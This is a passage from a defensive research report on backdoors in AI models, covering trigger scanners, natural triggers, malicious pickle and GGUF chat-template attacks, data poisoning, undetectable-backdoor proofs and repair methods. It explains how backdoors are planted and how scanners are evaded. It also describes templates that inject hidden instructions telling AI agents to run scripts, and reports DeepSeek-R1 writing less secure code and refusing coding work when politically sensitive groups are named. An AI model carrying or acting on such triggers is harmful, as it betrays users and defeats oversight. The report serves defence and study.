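Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their own models for the fixed-reply task:

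| Model family | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83.3% | Not finished in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% |

No number of detections out of 6 or 12 gives the percentages in the last column, but they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. The BAIT figures therefore probably include one extra model in each family. The two scanners may have caught about the same number of Phi and Llama models, which would make their results closer than they look.

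BAIT is poorly suited to natural backdoors. Its theory covers poisoned data, and with $\epsilon=0$ the bound is zero, so it gives no reason to expect a strong link in a clean model. The search would still return something, because clean models also have sentences they produce easily, such as a standard refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the planted one, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. An easily produced sentence is a backdoor only if some trigger brings it out, and BAIT does not search for triggers. It would also miss a natural trigger that makes a model write worse code in many different ways, because there is no fixed sentence to find.

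### Working triggers that nobody planted

A user who has a suspicious sentence from BAIT might next search for a string that produces it. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 tested this kind of search. Its organisers gave entrants poisoned language models from the open Pythia family, along with the sentences that the planted triggers produced. The entrants had to find the triggers.

According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), many entrants found strings that produced the right sentences nearly every time, but those strings hardly resembled the planted ones. The best entries scored about 0.17 on a recall measure based on overlapping wording, while random guesses scored 0.14. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), written by participants, calls the working strings that weren't planted "unintended triggers" and reports that they were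 hard to tell from the intended ones.

Finding a string that makes a model produce a known sentence is therefore weak evidence that anyone planted that string. It is also not enough to show a natural backdoor. The models were poisoned, which may have made the sentences easier to elicit than in a clean model. An entrant's string also only had to make the sentence follow it, whereas a backdoor trigger has to work when added to most ordinary prompts. Testing the entrants' strings in a range of prompts on the original Pythia models would show how many were natural triggers.

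Some methods deliberately exclude natural triggers from the search. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) excludes words already strongly associated with the target reply, such as "magnificent", which rightly pushes a sentiment model towards "positive". This rule makes sense for finding planted triggers, but it could also exclude "tomatoes", which turned the predicted sentiment of film reviews negative even though it is not a word of criticism. A user looking for natural triggers should keep such words in the search and judge each one separately.

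### TrojAI's work on language models

In the TrojAI final report's chapter on natural Trojans in language models, Reese and colleagues define them as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from patterns, biases or correlations in training data nobody tampered with. An existing pattern in the input works as a "proxy trigger". This definition is broader than Tao and colleagues' because it does not require the pattern to work on most inputs, so a model that gives a biased answer to one kind of question would qualify.

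Reese and colleagues studied how planted triggers change attention. Despite the chapter's title, they did not search for natural triggers, and they noted that very few studies exist. They used a poisoned Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, a clean Gemma-2 model with 9 billion, and two poisoned copies of the Gemma model.

The Llama model had learned to give harmful replies when a prompt ended with "CalatheaOrnata". It agreed to help rob a bank when the trigger was present and otherwise refused. Attention from its reply to the trigger was high. One Gemma copy had learned to answer condescendingly when a prompt contained "thick", and the other when it contained "seriously". Over five prompts for each word, the trigger word received more attention in the copy poisoned with it than in the other two models.

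A model could easily show both this pattern and the one Microsoft found, in which the rest of the prompt attends very little to the trigger. The two groups measured attention from different parts of the text. Microsoft measured it from the words of the question. In the Llama example, the trigger came last in the prompt, so the words of the question could not attend to it, and the attention came from the reply.

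The results are also limited. The Llama comparison uses one question and no clean model, and the ten prompts in total for Gemma are too few to establish a threshold. Reese and colleagues suggest a similar study of naturally trojaned models as future work, but there is no evidence yet on whether natural triggers draw attention the way planted ones do.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

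*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a possible natural trigger in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model, which has 671 billion parameters, in January 2025. CrowdStrike tested it by running the downloaded weights directly, so no outside filter could have affected the results.

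The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 versions of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In one version, the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Others mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The researchers ran each combination five times and had another language model rate the code for security. This judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of the 85 replies that a person also rated.

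DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added words, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this rise of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

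The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 replies. If the baseline also rests on 250 and none of the words had any effect, about two of the 120 altered versions would still show a gap this large by chance. CrowdStrike says that several of the differences were statistically significant but does not publish the tests. It also gives no figure for an industrial control system outside Tibet, so the type of system may account for part of the change. The general pattern is more convincing, because the bad results clustered around politically sensitive groups and also appeared in a smaller model distilled from R1.

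CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that the model learned to associate certain names with something bad during training on political values, and that this association spread to unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm the cause, and its tests don't distinguish this explanation from others, such as a shortage of good code mentioning those names in the training data.

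This case meets some of the conditions for a natural backdoor but clearly fails another. The model codes well, and mentioning Tibet does not change what secure code looks like. But the trigger has to work on most inputs, and on these figures it made only about a tenth of the otherwise secure code insecure, so "bias" describes the insecure code better than "backdoor" does. The refusals come closer at 45%, though DeepSeek may have intended them, in which case they are not natural. It is also unknown whether anybody tampered with the model, because the training data is not public.

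This harm still matters because developers who work for these groups are the most likely to trigger it, and they have no reason to suspect their own organisation's name. An attacker would gain little from it, since anyone who can edit the system prompt has easier ways to get bad code.

Neither scanner would be likely to report it. BAIT looks for a fixed sentence, and the insecure code doesn't contain one. Microsoft's scanner requires a trigger that more than doubles the rate of flawed code, and the Tibet prompt raised it by less than half. The refusals are worded almost identically, but if 45% of replies are identical and the rest all differ, only about 20% of pairs of replies match, too few to cross the similarity threshold. The scanner's 24 questions also include no coding tasks, so the refusals might not appear at all.

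### Starting from a particular harm

A search is easier if the user decides in advance which behaviour to look for. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for planted triggers that are ideas, such as the belief that the year is 2028. They started from the harmful action and looked for a steering vector, a list of numbers that causes the action when added to the model's internal activations. They then tried to describe the trigger by comparing the vector with features that people can interpret. The method recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

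CrowdStrike's method of testing a list of words is cruder but currently more practical for finding natural triggers. The user picks tasks and a way to score the harm, adds each word from the list to the same tasks, and compares the results with those for random words of similar length. If 19% of a model's code is vulnerable without the word, about 35 replies with the word and 35 without are usually enough to detect a word that raises the share above half. Detecting an effect as small as the one for Tibet takes about 400 of each, on different tasks rather than repeats of the same ones. Any word that stands out needs a second test on new tasks.

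## What scans of a public model repository cover

Most people who download a model rely on the warnings that a repository shows next to its files and never search the weights for triggers. On Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, those warnings come from file scanners, which check model files for malicious code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major model hub that integrates scanners, so users of other hubs usually have less information to rely on.

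A downloaded model carries four risks. The file may contain malicious code that runs on the user's computer. The chat template, a small program that prepares each conversation for a language model, may add instructions that the user never sees. The weights may contain an injected backdoor, a natural one, or both, even if the file has no malicious code and the template adds no hidden instructions.

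### Code that runs when a model loads

Much of the danger in model files comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects and the default format for PyTorch weights. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Some of these instructions import and call Python functions, which can rebuild a grid of weights. An attacker can use the same instructions to call `exec`, which runs any Python code it receives as text, and that code runs as soon as the user loads the model.

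Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file each time somebody uploads a change. ClamAV used to miss pickle attacks, but Cisco says it can now detect them in two common file types, .pt and .pkl. A second scan reads a pickle's instructions without executing them, lists the functions the file imports and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns that this second scan is "not 100% foolproof".

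The site also shows results from outside companies. JFrog's scanner checks any code in a model file for signs of malicious use, and Protect AI's looks for known ways to attack the programs that load models. VirusTotal (2025) added its results in October 2025. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a missing badge can mean that the file is still waiting for its scan or that the scan failed, so a file without a warning has not necessarily passed.

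Scanners that look for dangerous functions check files against a list, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library. An attacker can also write a file that the scanner cannot read properly. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models whose files gave an outsider control of the user's computer. Their creator had compressed the files in an unusual format and deliberately placed an error just after the malicious instructions.

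Python executes a pickle's instructions in order, so the malicious code ran before Python reached the error. Because of the error, Hugging Face's pickle scanner missed the dangerous functions that preceded it. Protect AI and ClamAV also found no problem, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. The two models seem to have been online for more than eight months before Hugging Face removed them and improved its scanner.

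The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only the numbers. PyTorch also has a restricted loader for pickle files, but *SafePickle* (2026) reports that this loader blocks 15% of the files on Hugging Face, which gives users a reason to turn it off.

File scans and the safetensors format don't protect against a backdoor that the model has learned. Gu and colleagues' poisoned traffic-sign network can run the same code as its clean counterpart, because the two differ only in the values of their weights. Somebody has to run the network on a picture with a yellow square or analyse the weights to discover that the square changes the output, and file scanners do neither. Saving the poisoned network as safetensors would remove any executable code but leave the backdoor intact.

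File scanners can find one kind of backdoor, the architectural backdoor, which lies in the network's structure instead of its learned weights. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* lists a check for it. For example, an attacker could add a branch of operations that reacts to a trigger. Those operations are written out in the file, so a scanner can look for them without running the model.

### Unsafe files and malicious files

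Published counts of "unsafe" models range from a handful to tens of thousands because they measure different things. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) examined the 4,023 most downloaded of 555,755 repositories on Hugging Face. It found 22,834 model files, 13,466 (59%) of which used formats that can carry executable code. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged only 38% of those.

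That percentage slightly understates the scanner's performance, because the scanner checked only pickle-based formats. Casey and colleagues' breakdown by format implies that it flagged about 60% of the pickle-based files and almost none of the others. Many of the flags were also mild, for functions that ordinary models need.

Casey and colleagues then tried to insert harmless test code into 10,528 of the files and succeeded with 96% of them. Anyone who can edit a pickle file can add code to it, so this result describes the file formats and doesn't mean that 96% of the files were dangerous to download. In some formats, the inserted code ran only if the user took an extra step to execute it.

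To look for real attacks, the researchers loaded 12,973 model files in an isolated environment and recorded what each one did. Fourteen, or about one in 930, were malicious. Nine of these opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the computer. The other five looked more like experiments, including one that printed "pwnd!" and three that opened a web browser.

Protect AI's figures from April 2025 are much larger. The company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, about 3.7% of the repositories were flagged. But Protect AI treats any ability to execute code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, so most of these models may be harmless. That policy makes sense for blocking risky files, but it means the total can't be used as a count of attacks.

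Malicious code can also be outside the model file. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), describes a script in the repository that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, and that somebody had probably inflated the number. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

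### Hidden instructions in a chat template

People who run language models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files, which contain both the weights and a chat template. The program running the model uses the template to turn each conversation into the exact text the model receives. An attacker who changes the template can therefore add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights, and the user sees the model's replies but not the added instructions.

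In the largest search for such templates, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan, published on the security site Malspark as *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, found five malicious GGUF models with a total of 2,428 downloads. According to *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, by the Hong Kong journalist 黃, the total had reached 2,807 by 29 November, when Hugging Face had removed all five.

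Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. In each file, the weights were followed by a Windows program that lets an attacker control the computer. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file listed in its header, so the extra data had no effect on the model. Days after uploading the files, the attacker changed the templates in them to make the models begin each answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it.

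A scanner that reads only templates would have found nothing wrong with these two models before 26 November. A pass therefore applies only to the version of the files the scanner read.

The other three models came from the account timdedid and targeted AI agents, programs that let a language model carry out actions on a computer. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian press report, says that Düzgün could not determine what the script contained.

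To the user, the timdedid models behave much like models with an injected backdoor, since a trigger phrase produces an action the attacker wants. But the trigger is written in the template, where anyone can read it. A test of the weights without the template would miss it.

Düzgün's tool, gguf-radar, inspects templates and looks for hidden data without running the model, so it cannot test whether the weights respond to a trigger. The scan of 3.27 million repositories therefore provides no evidence about backdoors in their weights, though readers of a headline about five malicious models in millions might think it does.

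Five in 3,273,389 is about 1.5 per million, but this is not a reliable estimate of the rate of malicious models. Many of the repositories have no GGUF files. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* puts the number of public GGUF files in the hundreds of thousands, so the rate among models that could have this problem is higher. The count also excludes anything that Hugging Face had already removed and anything that uses a trick the tool does not recognise.

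All of these figures come from Düzgün, who wrote the tool and ran the scan. Both press reports repeat Düzgün's account, and neither describes anyone independently repeating the scan. Hugging Face removed the five models, which is some evidence that they were malicious but doesn't help estimate how many malicious models the scan missed.

### The missing scan of the weights

Nobody appears to have published a large scan of public models' weights for backdoors, so the rate of injected backdoors in public repositories is unknown. The rate is above zero, because two of the poisoned language models in Microsoft's scanner test came from a public repository, but it cannot be estimated from those two models.

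Results from *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) suggest why such a scan would be difficult. Its scanner labels each model backdoored, suspicious or clean. In a test on five backdoored and 17 clean models, it labelled four of the backdoored models correctly, but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models suspicious. The researchers had adjusted the scanner's rule on these same models, and they warn that the results do not estimate its accuracy on other models.

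Computing time might not be the main obstacle. The scanner took between 6.6 and 145.6 seconds per model. Even at the slowest speed, a thousand machines could scan 3.27 million models in less than six days, although downloading the files and scanning much larger models would add time.

False alarms are a bigger problem. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would produce about 33,000 alarms on a repository of this size, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

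The evidence on natural backdoors is better, but it comes from the small samples that Tao, Chen and their colleagues searched. No study has searched a sample that represents a whole repository.

| Risk | Scanners that look for it | Evidence of how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the file | Hugging Face's own file scanners and those of Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal | Casey and colleagues found 14 malicious files among 12,973 in 2024 |
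| Tampered chat template | gguf-radar, for GGUF files | Düzgün found five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories in November 2026 |
| Injected backdoor in the weights | Backdoor scanners such as Neural Cleanse, BAIT and Microsoft's, which the user has to run | Unknown, as no large scan of public weights was found |
| Natural backdoor in the weights | Trigger inversion, which the user has to run | Common in small samples of image and text classifiers, unclear for models that generate text |

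Hugging Face's automatic scans look mainly for malicious code, and the few large counts cover code and templates. A reader who sees "no issues found" next to a model learns very little about either kind of backdoor in its weights.

### Backdoors that the publisher doesn't know about

Choosing a trustworthy publisher gives less protection if an outsider can plant a backdoor through the training data. Developers train language models on text from the public web, where an attacker can publish pages that may end up in the training data.

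Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents in the training text matters more than the percentage. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which becomes impractical for large models. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

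The researchers trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

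The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents amount to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data. This is relevant to public repositories because many of their models are fine-tuned, often on datasets that the publisher did not write.

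The results don't show that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor in every model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and many open-weight models have far more than 13 billion parameters. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Still, 250 documents is few enough that an honest publisher could pass on an injected backdoor without knowing it. Signing the file would not prevent this, since a signature proves only who published it.

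Many models on Hugging Face are also edited copies of other people's models. Thousands of them are "abliterated", which means that somebody has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. The usual method compares the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction $r$ that is associated with refusing. It then removes that direction from the output of a weight matrix $W$:

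$$W' = W - r\,r^{\top}W$$

where $r$ has length 1. The edited layer can no longer add anything along $r$, so the model refuses much less often.

Abliteration is not a backdoor, because it changes the model's behaviour without any trigger, and publishers usually advertise it in the model's name. But it makes tampering harder to spot. A user could normally compare a copy's weights with the original's and treat any difference as suspicious. With an abliterated model, differences are expected, and someone could add a backdoor in the same edit. Attackers can also exploit demand for such models by disguising malicious models as uncensored ones, and both Mir2k models were described as uncensored. An edited copy may also keep the original's natural triggers, since related models often share them.

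A model's behaviour can also differ between kinds of hardware, so a test on one machine may not match what happens on another.

### Why a clean scan cannot prove that there is no backdoor

Better scanners would find more backdoors, but there is a mathematical limit to what any scanner can guarantee. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

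"Undetectable" has a precise meaning in this work. Let $f$ be a model from honest training and $\tilde{f}$ one from the attacker's version of the training. Let $D$ be a scanner that outputs 1 for "backdoored". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient $D$,

$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde{f})=1]-\Pr[D(f)=1]\big|\le\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is so small that it can be ignored. "Efficient" excludes scanners that would need an astronomical amount of time, such as one that tries every possible secret key.

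The formula means the scanner has to treat both models almost identically. If it passes 95% of honest models, it also passes about 95% of backdoored ones. It could avoid passing backdoored models by rejecting every model, but then it would be useless for choosing one.

The strength of this result depends on what the scanner can access. In the black-box setting, it can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can then put an undetectable backdoor in any model with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model gives the attacker's output if it detects a valid signature in the input and otherwise behaves normally. Without the key, a tester has practically no chance of sending an input that activates the backdoor.

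This requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. However, someone who downloads the weights might notice the machinery that checks signatures, so the risk is mainly to people who use a model through a company's servers.

For downloaded models the white-box setting matters more. As *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, the scanner then sees every weight and the training data as well. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that undetectable backdoors are possible here too, but only for certain simple networks. One of these computes random features of the input $x$:

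$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

The numbers $w_i$ and $b_i$ are drawn at random and never trained. Training only sets how much weight each feature gets in the final answer.

The attacker picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $w_i$ so that $\langle w_i,s\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

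$$\phi_i(x+s)\approx-\phi_i(x)$$

If the classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a weighted sum of these features, its answer flips. To anyone who doesn't know $s$, the $w_i$ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The attacker can use exactly the training data and algorithm the customer asked for and tamper only with the random numbers, so checking the data and code would not reveal the backdoor.

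*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The models people download are very different from these networks. Later researchers extended such proofs to arbitrary networks and language models, but with a cryptographic tool that is still far too slow to use in practice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) cites a recent preprint that suggests a version for pretrained image classifiers.

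Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that some backdoors in deep networks can't be reliably detected, even by scanners with unlimited computing time. In their construction, the honest and backdoored models come from almost the same distribution, so there is hardly any difference to find. The network has to start with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, which is unusual in downloaded models. The backdoor lets the attacker change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, whereas a normal trigger forces a chosen label.

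For an ordinary image classifier or language model, there is no practical proof that a planted backdoor can escape every scanner that sees the weights. Many attackers use simple poisoning, and existing scanners catch a good share of the resulting backdoors in tests. The theorems do rule out a general method that could certify any model as free of backdoors. A clean scan is still useful evidence, but only against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can find.

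The theory also has a connection to natural backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in the random-feature construction, the planted backdoor may be impossible to detect, but someone without the secret can efficiently find changes to the input that fool the model even better than the attacker's.

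## How to remove natural backdoors or limit their use

A user who finds a natural trigger could switch to another model, but models trained on the same data often share triggers, so the replacement may be no safer. The user could instead keep the model and filter its inputs, which is the easiest defence to try because it leaves the model unchanged.

### Filtering inputs

STRIP is a filter for image classifiers that relies on planted triggers being hard to drown out. It blends each incoming image with many clean ones, runs the model on every blend, and computes the average entropy of the predictions:

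$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_{n,i}\log_2 p_{n,i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of blends and $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the model gives label $i$ on blend $n$. When a photograph of a dog is blended with a bus, and then with a teapot, the model spreads its probability over different labels each time, so the entropy is high. If the photograph carries a planted trigger, the model tends to give the attacker's label on every blend, so the entropy is low. A prediction split evenly between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split has 0.08 bits. STRIP rejects images whose entropy is below a threshold.

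Tao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold so that it rejected 1% of clean images, then tested it on 1,000 images with natural triggers. STRIP missed fewer than 20% of the images with universal patches on only four of 20 ImageNet models, and fewer than 20% of those with label-specific patches on only one. It protected none of the models against feature triggers, which include photo filters. Even a detector that misses only 20% of triggered images is a weak defence against an attacker who can submit several photographs.

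The entropy test fails because a natural trigger relies on features the model learned from ordinary images. When an image containing the trigger is blended with a clean image, the clean image adds similar features, and the trigger often fails to determine the prediction. Poisoned training probably also makes a planted trigger more robust, because it trains the model to respond to the trigger whatever else is in the picture. A search for a natural trigger only requires the trigger to work at full strength on one image at a time.

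Activation Clustering did no better. It uses the model's last hidden layer to split the images for each label into two clusters, then measures how far apart the clusters are. A clear gap suggests that one cluster contains triggered images, but in Tao and colleagues' tests, sets that included natural triggers scored about the same as clean sets.

CodePurify, a filter for source code, had more success. It finds suspicious tokens with an entropy-based score and replaces them using a language model. In Chen and colleagues' tests on defect detection, it reduced the triggers' success rate from 37.7% to 15.4% on CodeBERT and from 68.1% to 29.1% on UniXcoder, while accuracy fell by 0.2 and 2.4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues consider its results too inconsistent across tasks to rely on, but more than halving the success rate is useful to someone who cannot retrain the model. A user could also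 rename every variable to something neutral before the model reads the code. This would remove all triggers in variable names, but it would probably lower accuracy somewhat because names carry information.

Some filters from TrojAI, a detection programme, learn from examples. Reese and colleagues describe one trained on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned. It compares a model's activations on a new image with its activations on 300 clean images, and corrects the new activations if they look wrong. With the filter in place, planted triggers succeeded only 7% of the time. Because the filter was trained on planted triggers, there is little reason to expect it to catch natural ones. Trigger inversion can supply plenty of natural triggers for training a similar filter, but nobody seems to have tried this.

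### Covering part of the image

PatchCleanser tries to recover the correct answer instead of rejecting the image. It covers one part of the image with a black square, runs the model, and repeats this for every position. If all the predictions agree, it outputs that label. If they disagree, one of the squares may have covered a trigger, so it adds a second square and checks again. If the first square hides the trigger, moving the second should not change the prediction. For some images, PatchCleanser can guarantee, or certify, that no patch up to a certain size will change the answer.

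Tao and colleagues found that PatchCleanser could certify only 0.20% of images with natural patch triggers and none with the other three kinds they tried, including dynamic patches, which move from image to image. The method only works if covering parts of a clean image with two black squares leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the squares cannot be very large. They therefore can't hide a trigger that spreads across the picture, a kind of trigger PatchCleanser was not designed for.

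That explanation is less convincing for ordinary patches. The patch that Tao and colleagues found for VGG16 changes only 0.9% of the picture, which a modest square could cover if the changed pixels are close together. But their size limit counts changed pixels wherever they are, so some of their "patches" may be scattered. Also, when the certified share is low, the model may still classify the other images correctly, even though the method cannot guarantee it. If the worry is a compact sticker, PatchCleanser is still worth testing on the sticker itself.

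Another method certifies models against universal adversarial perturbations. Its certified accuracy was 66% on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, but fell to 0% on both when Tao and colleagues added natural patches. The guarantee covers small changes to each pixel, but a patch can replace pixels completely.

### Pruning neurons

Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor from the weights when the trigger is unknown. It assumes that a planted backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, like those Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign networks. The user runs clean images through the model, removes the least active neurons, and fine-tunes what remains on a small clean dataset.

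A natural trigger does not have to use any such neurons. If it works by supplying features that also occur in clean images, the neurons it depends on are active on those images, and pruning keeps them. Tao and colleagues pruned their CIFAR-10 models, keeping the loss of accuracy below 2%, and searched the pruned models for new triggers. Patch triggers worked as well as before. Feature triggers became slightly weaker, with a large drop on only one model, which was already less vulnerable than the others.

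They report similar results for two other repair methods, but give no detailed numbers. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes unusually sensitive neurons. Neural Attention Distillation uses a teacher model to fine-tune the suspect model on a few clean images. Both methods aim to remove abnormal behaviour while preserving what the model learned from clean data, but natural backdoors come from that learning.

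The same problem probably affects SEAM, a method from the TrojAI programme. Reese and colleagues explain that it retrains a model on randomly labelled images until the model forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches the task again with a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. A planted backdoor should not return, because the clean images don't teach it, but a natural backdoor might, because they may contain the shortcut that caused it.

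### Hardening against the triggers a search finds

Model hardening retrains the model to give correct answers when a trigger is present. The MOTH framework, which Tao and colleagues adapted, looks for new triggers throughout the retraining. In outline, each round has two steps. With the weights $w$ fixed, the program runs a trigger inversion to find a trigger $g_{\theta^*}$ that works on the current model. It then keeps that trigger fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce

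$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_w(x),y)+\mathcal{L}(f_w(g_{\theta^*}(x)),y)\big]$$

where $y$ is the correct label. The first loss preserves ordinary accuracy, and the second teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Because the search starts again on the updated model, the retraining can also deal with triggers that appear after earlier ones stop working.

Tao and colleagues replaced MOTH's search with their own and hardened one CIFAR-10 model in two ways, once with patches and once with feature triggers:

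| | Original model | Hardened with patches | Hardened with feature triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Patch success | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
| Dynamic success | 75.36% | 11.48% | 52.86% |
| Input-aware success | 21.02% | 9.56% | 13.04% |
| Composite success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Filter success | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0% |
| DFST success | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

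Hardening with patches also worked against the two kinds of trigger whose patches vary with the image. If these are universal triggers scored on the whole test set, as in Tao and colleagues' main results, a trigger that does nothing would score about 10%. Scores of 11.48% and 9.56% would then mean the triggers had almost no effect, and the remaining 26.93% would mean patches still flip about a fifth of the images they could flip.

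Protection carried over poorly between classes of trigger. DFST triggers, which change a picture's style, still worked on 73.28% of images after hardening with patches, and patches still worked on 82.12% after hardening with feature triggers. A user would therefore have to harden the model against each class of trigger. Tao and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a model hardened against both, and they didn't test the hardened models against blends, reflections or the frequency triggers that look like ripples.

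The failure on composite triggers matters less than it seems, because the model's output on them may be reasonable. Training the model to ignore half of every picture would probably make it perform worse.

Hardening with patches lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, which Tao and colleagues call minor, but it raised the error rate from 6.93% to 8.96%, or almost 30% more mistakes. This may be worthwhile for a system that reads road signs if attackers can put stickers on them, but it makes less sense for a program that sorts holiday photographs.

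### Adversarial training

A developer can also start from a model that has had adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the most misleading small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the training. Tao and colleagues downloaded five ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with different values of $\epsilon$ and searched each for natural triggers.

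At low training strengths, patches still worked on more than 70% of images. At $\epsilon=5$, the search found no working patch within the size limit, but the model's accuracy on clean images was only 56.13%, compared with 75.80% for a normal model. Feature triggers succeeded 20% of the time at $\epsilon=1$, where accuracy was 70.43%, and 60% of the time at $\epsilon=3$. Stronger training therefore did not reliably give more protection.

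Part of the reason is that a patch changes a few pixels by a large amount. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, and a 22-by-22 patch changes each of its 1,452 values by 0.5. The straight-line (L2) size of that change is about 19, much larger than the changes used in even the strongest training. For most users, hardening looks like the better choice because it trains the model on the kind of trigger they worry about and reduces accuracy less.

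### Unlearning a trigger in a code model

Chen and colleagues used unlearning on code models. They added the triggers their search had found to code samples and fine-tuned the model to give the correct outputs. This is similar to hardening, except that the triggers come from a search completed beforehand.

They compared it with CodePurify and three other defences. Activation Clustering and KillBadCode remove suspicious samples from the training data, and DeCE changes the training procedure so that the model is less likely to overfit to a trigger. A user needs the training data for these three, which often rules them out for a downloaded model. The table gives the success rates of natural triggers in defect detection:

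| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 23.6% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| KillBadCode | 43.6% | 4.3% | 62.5% |
| DeCE | 47.1% | 11.6% | 68.4% |
| CodePurify | 15.4% | 4.6% | 29.1% |
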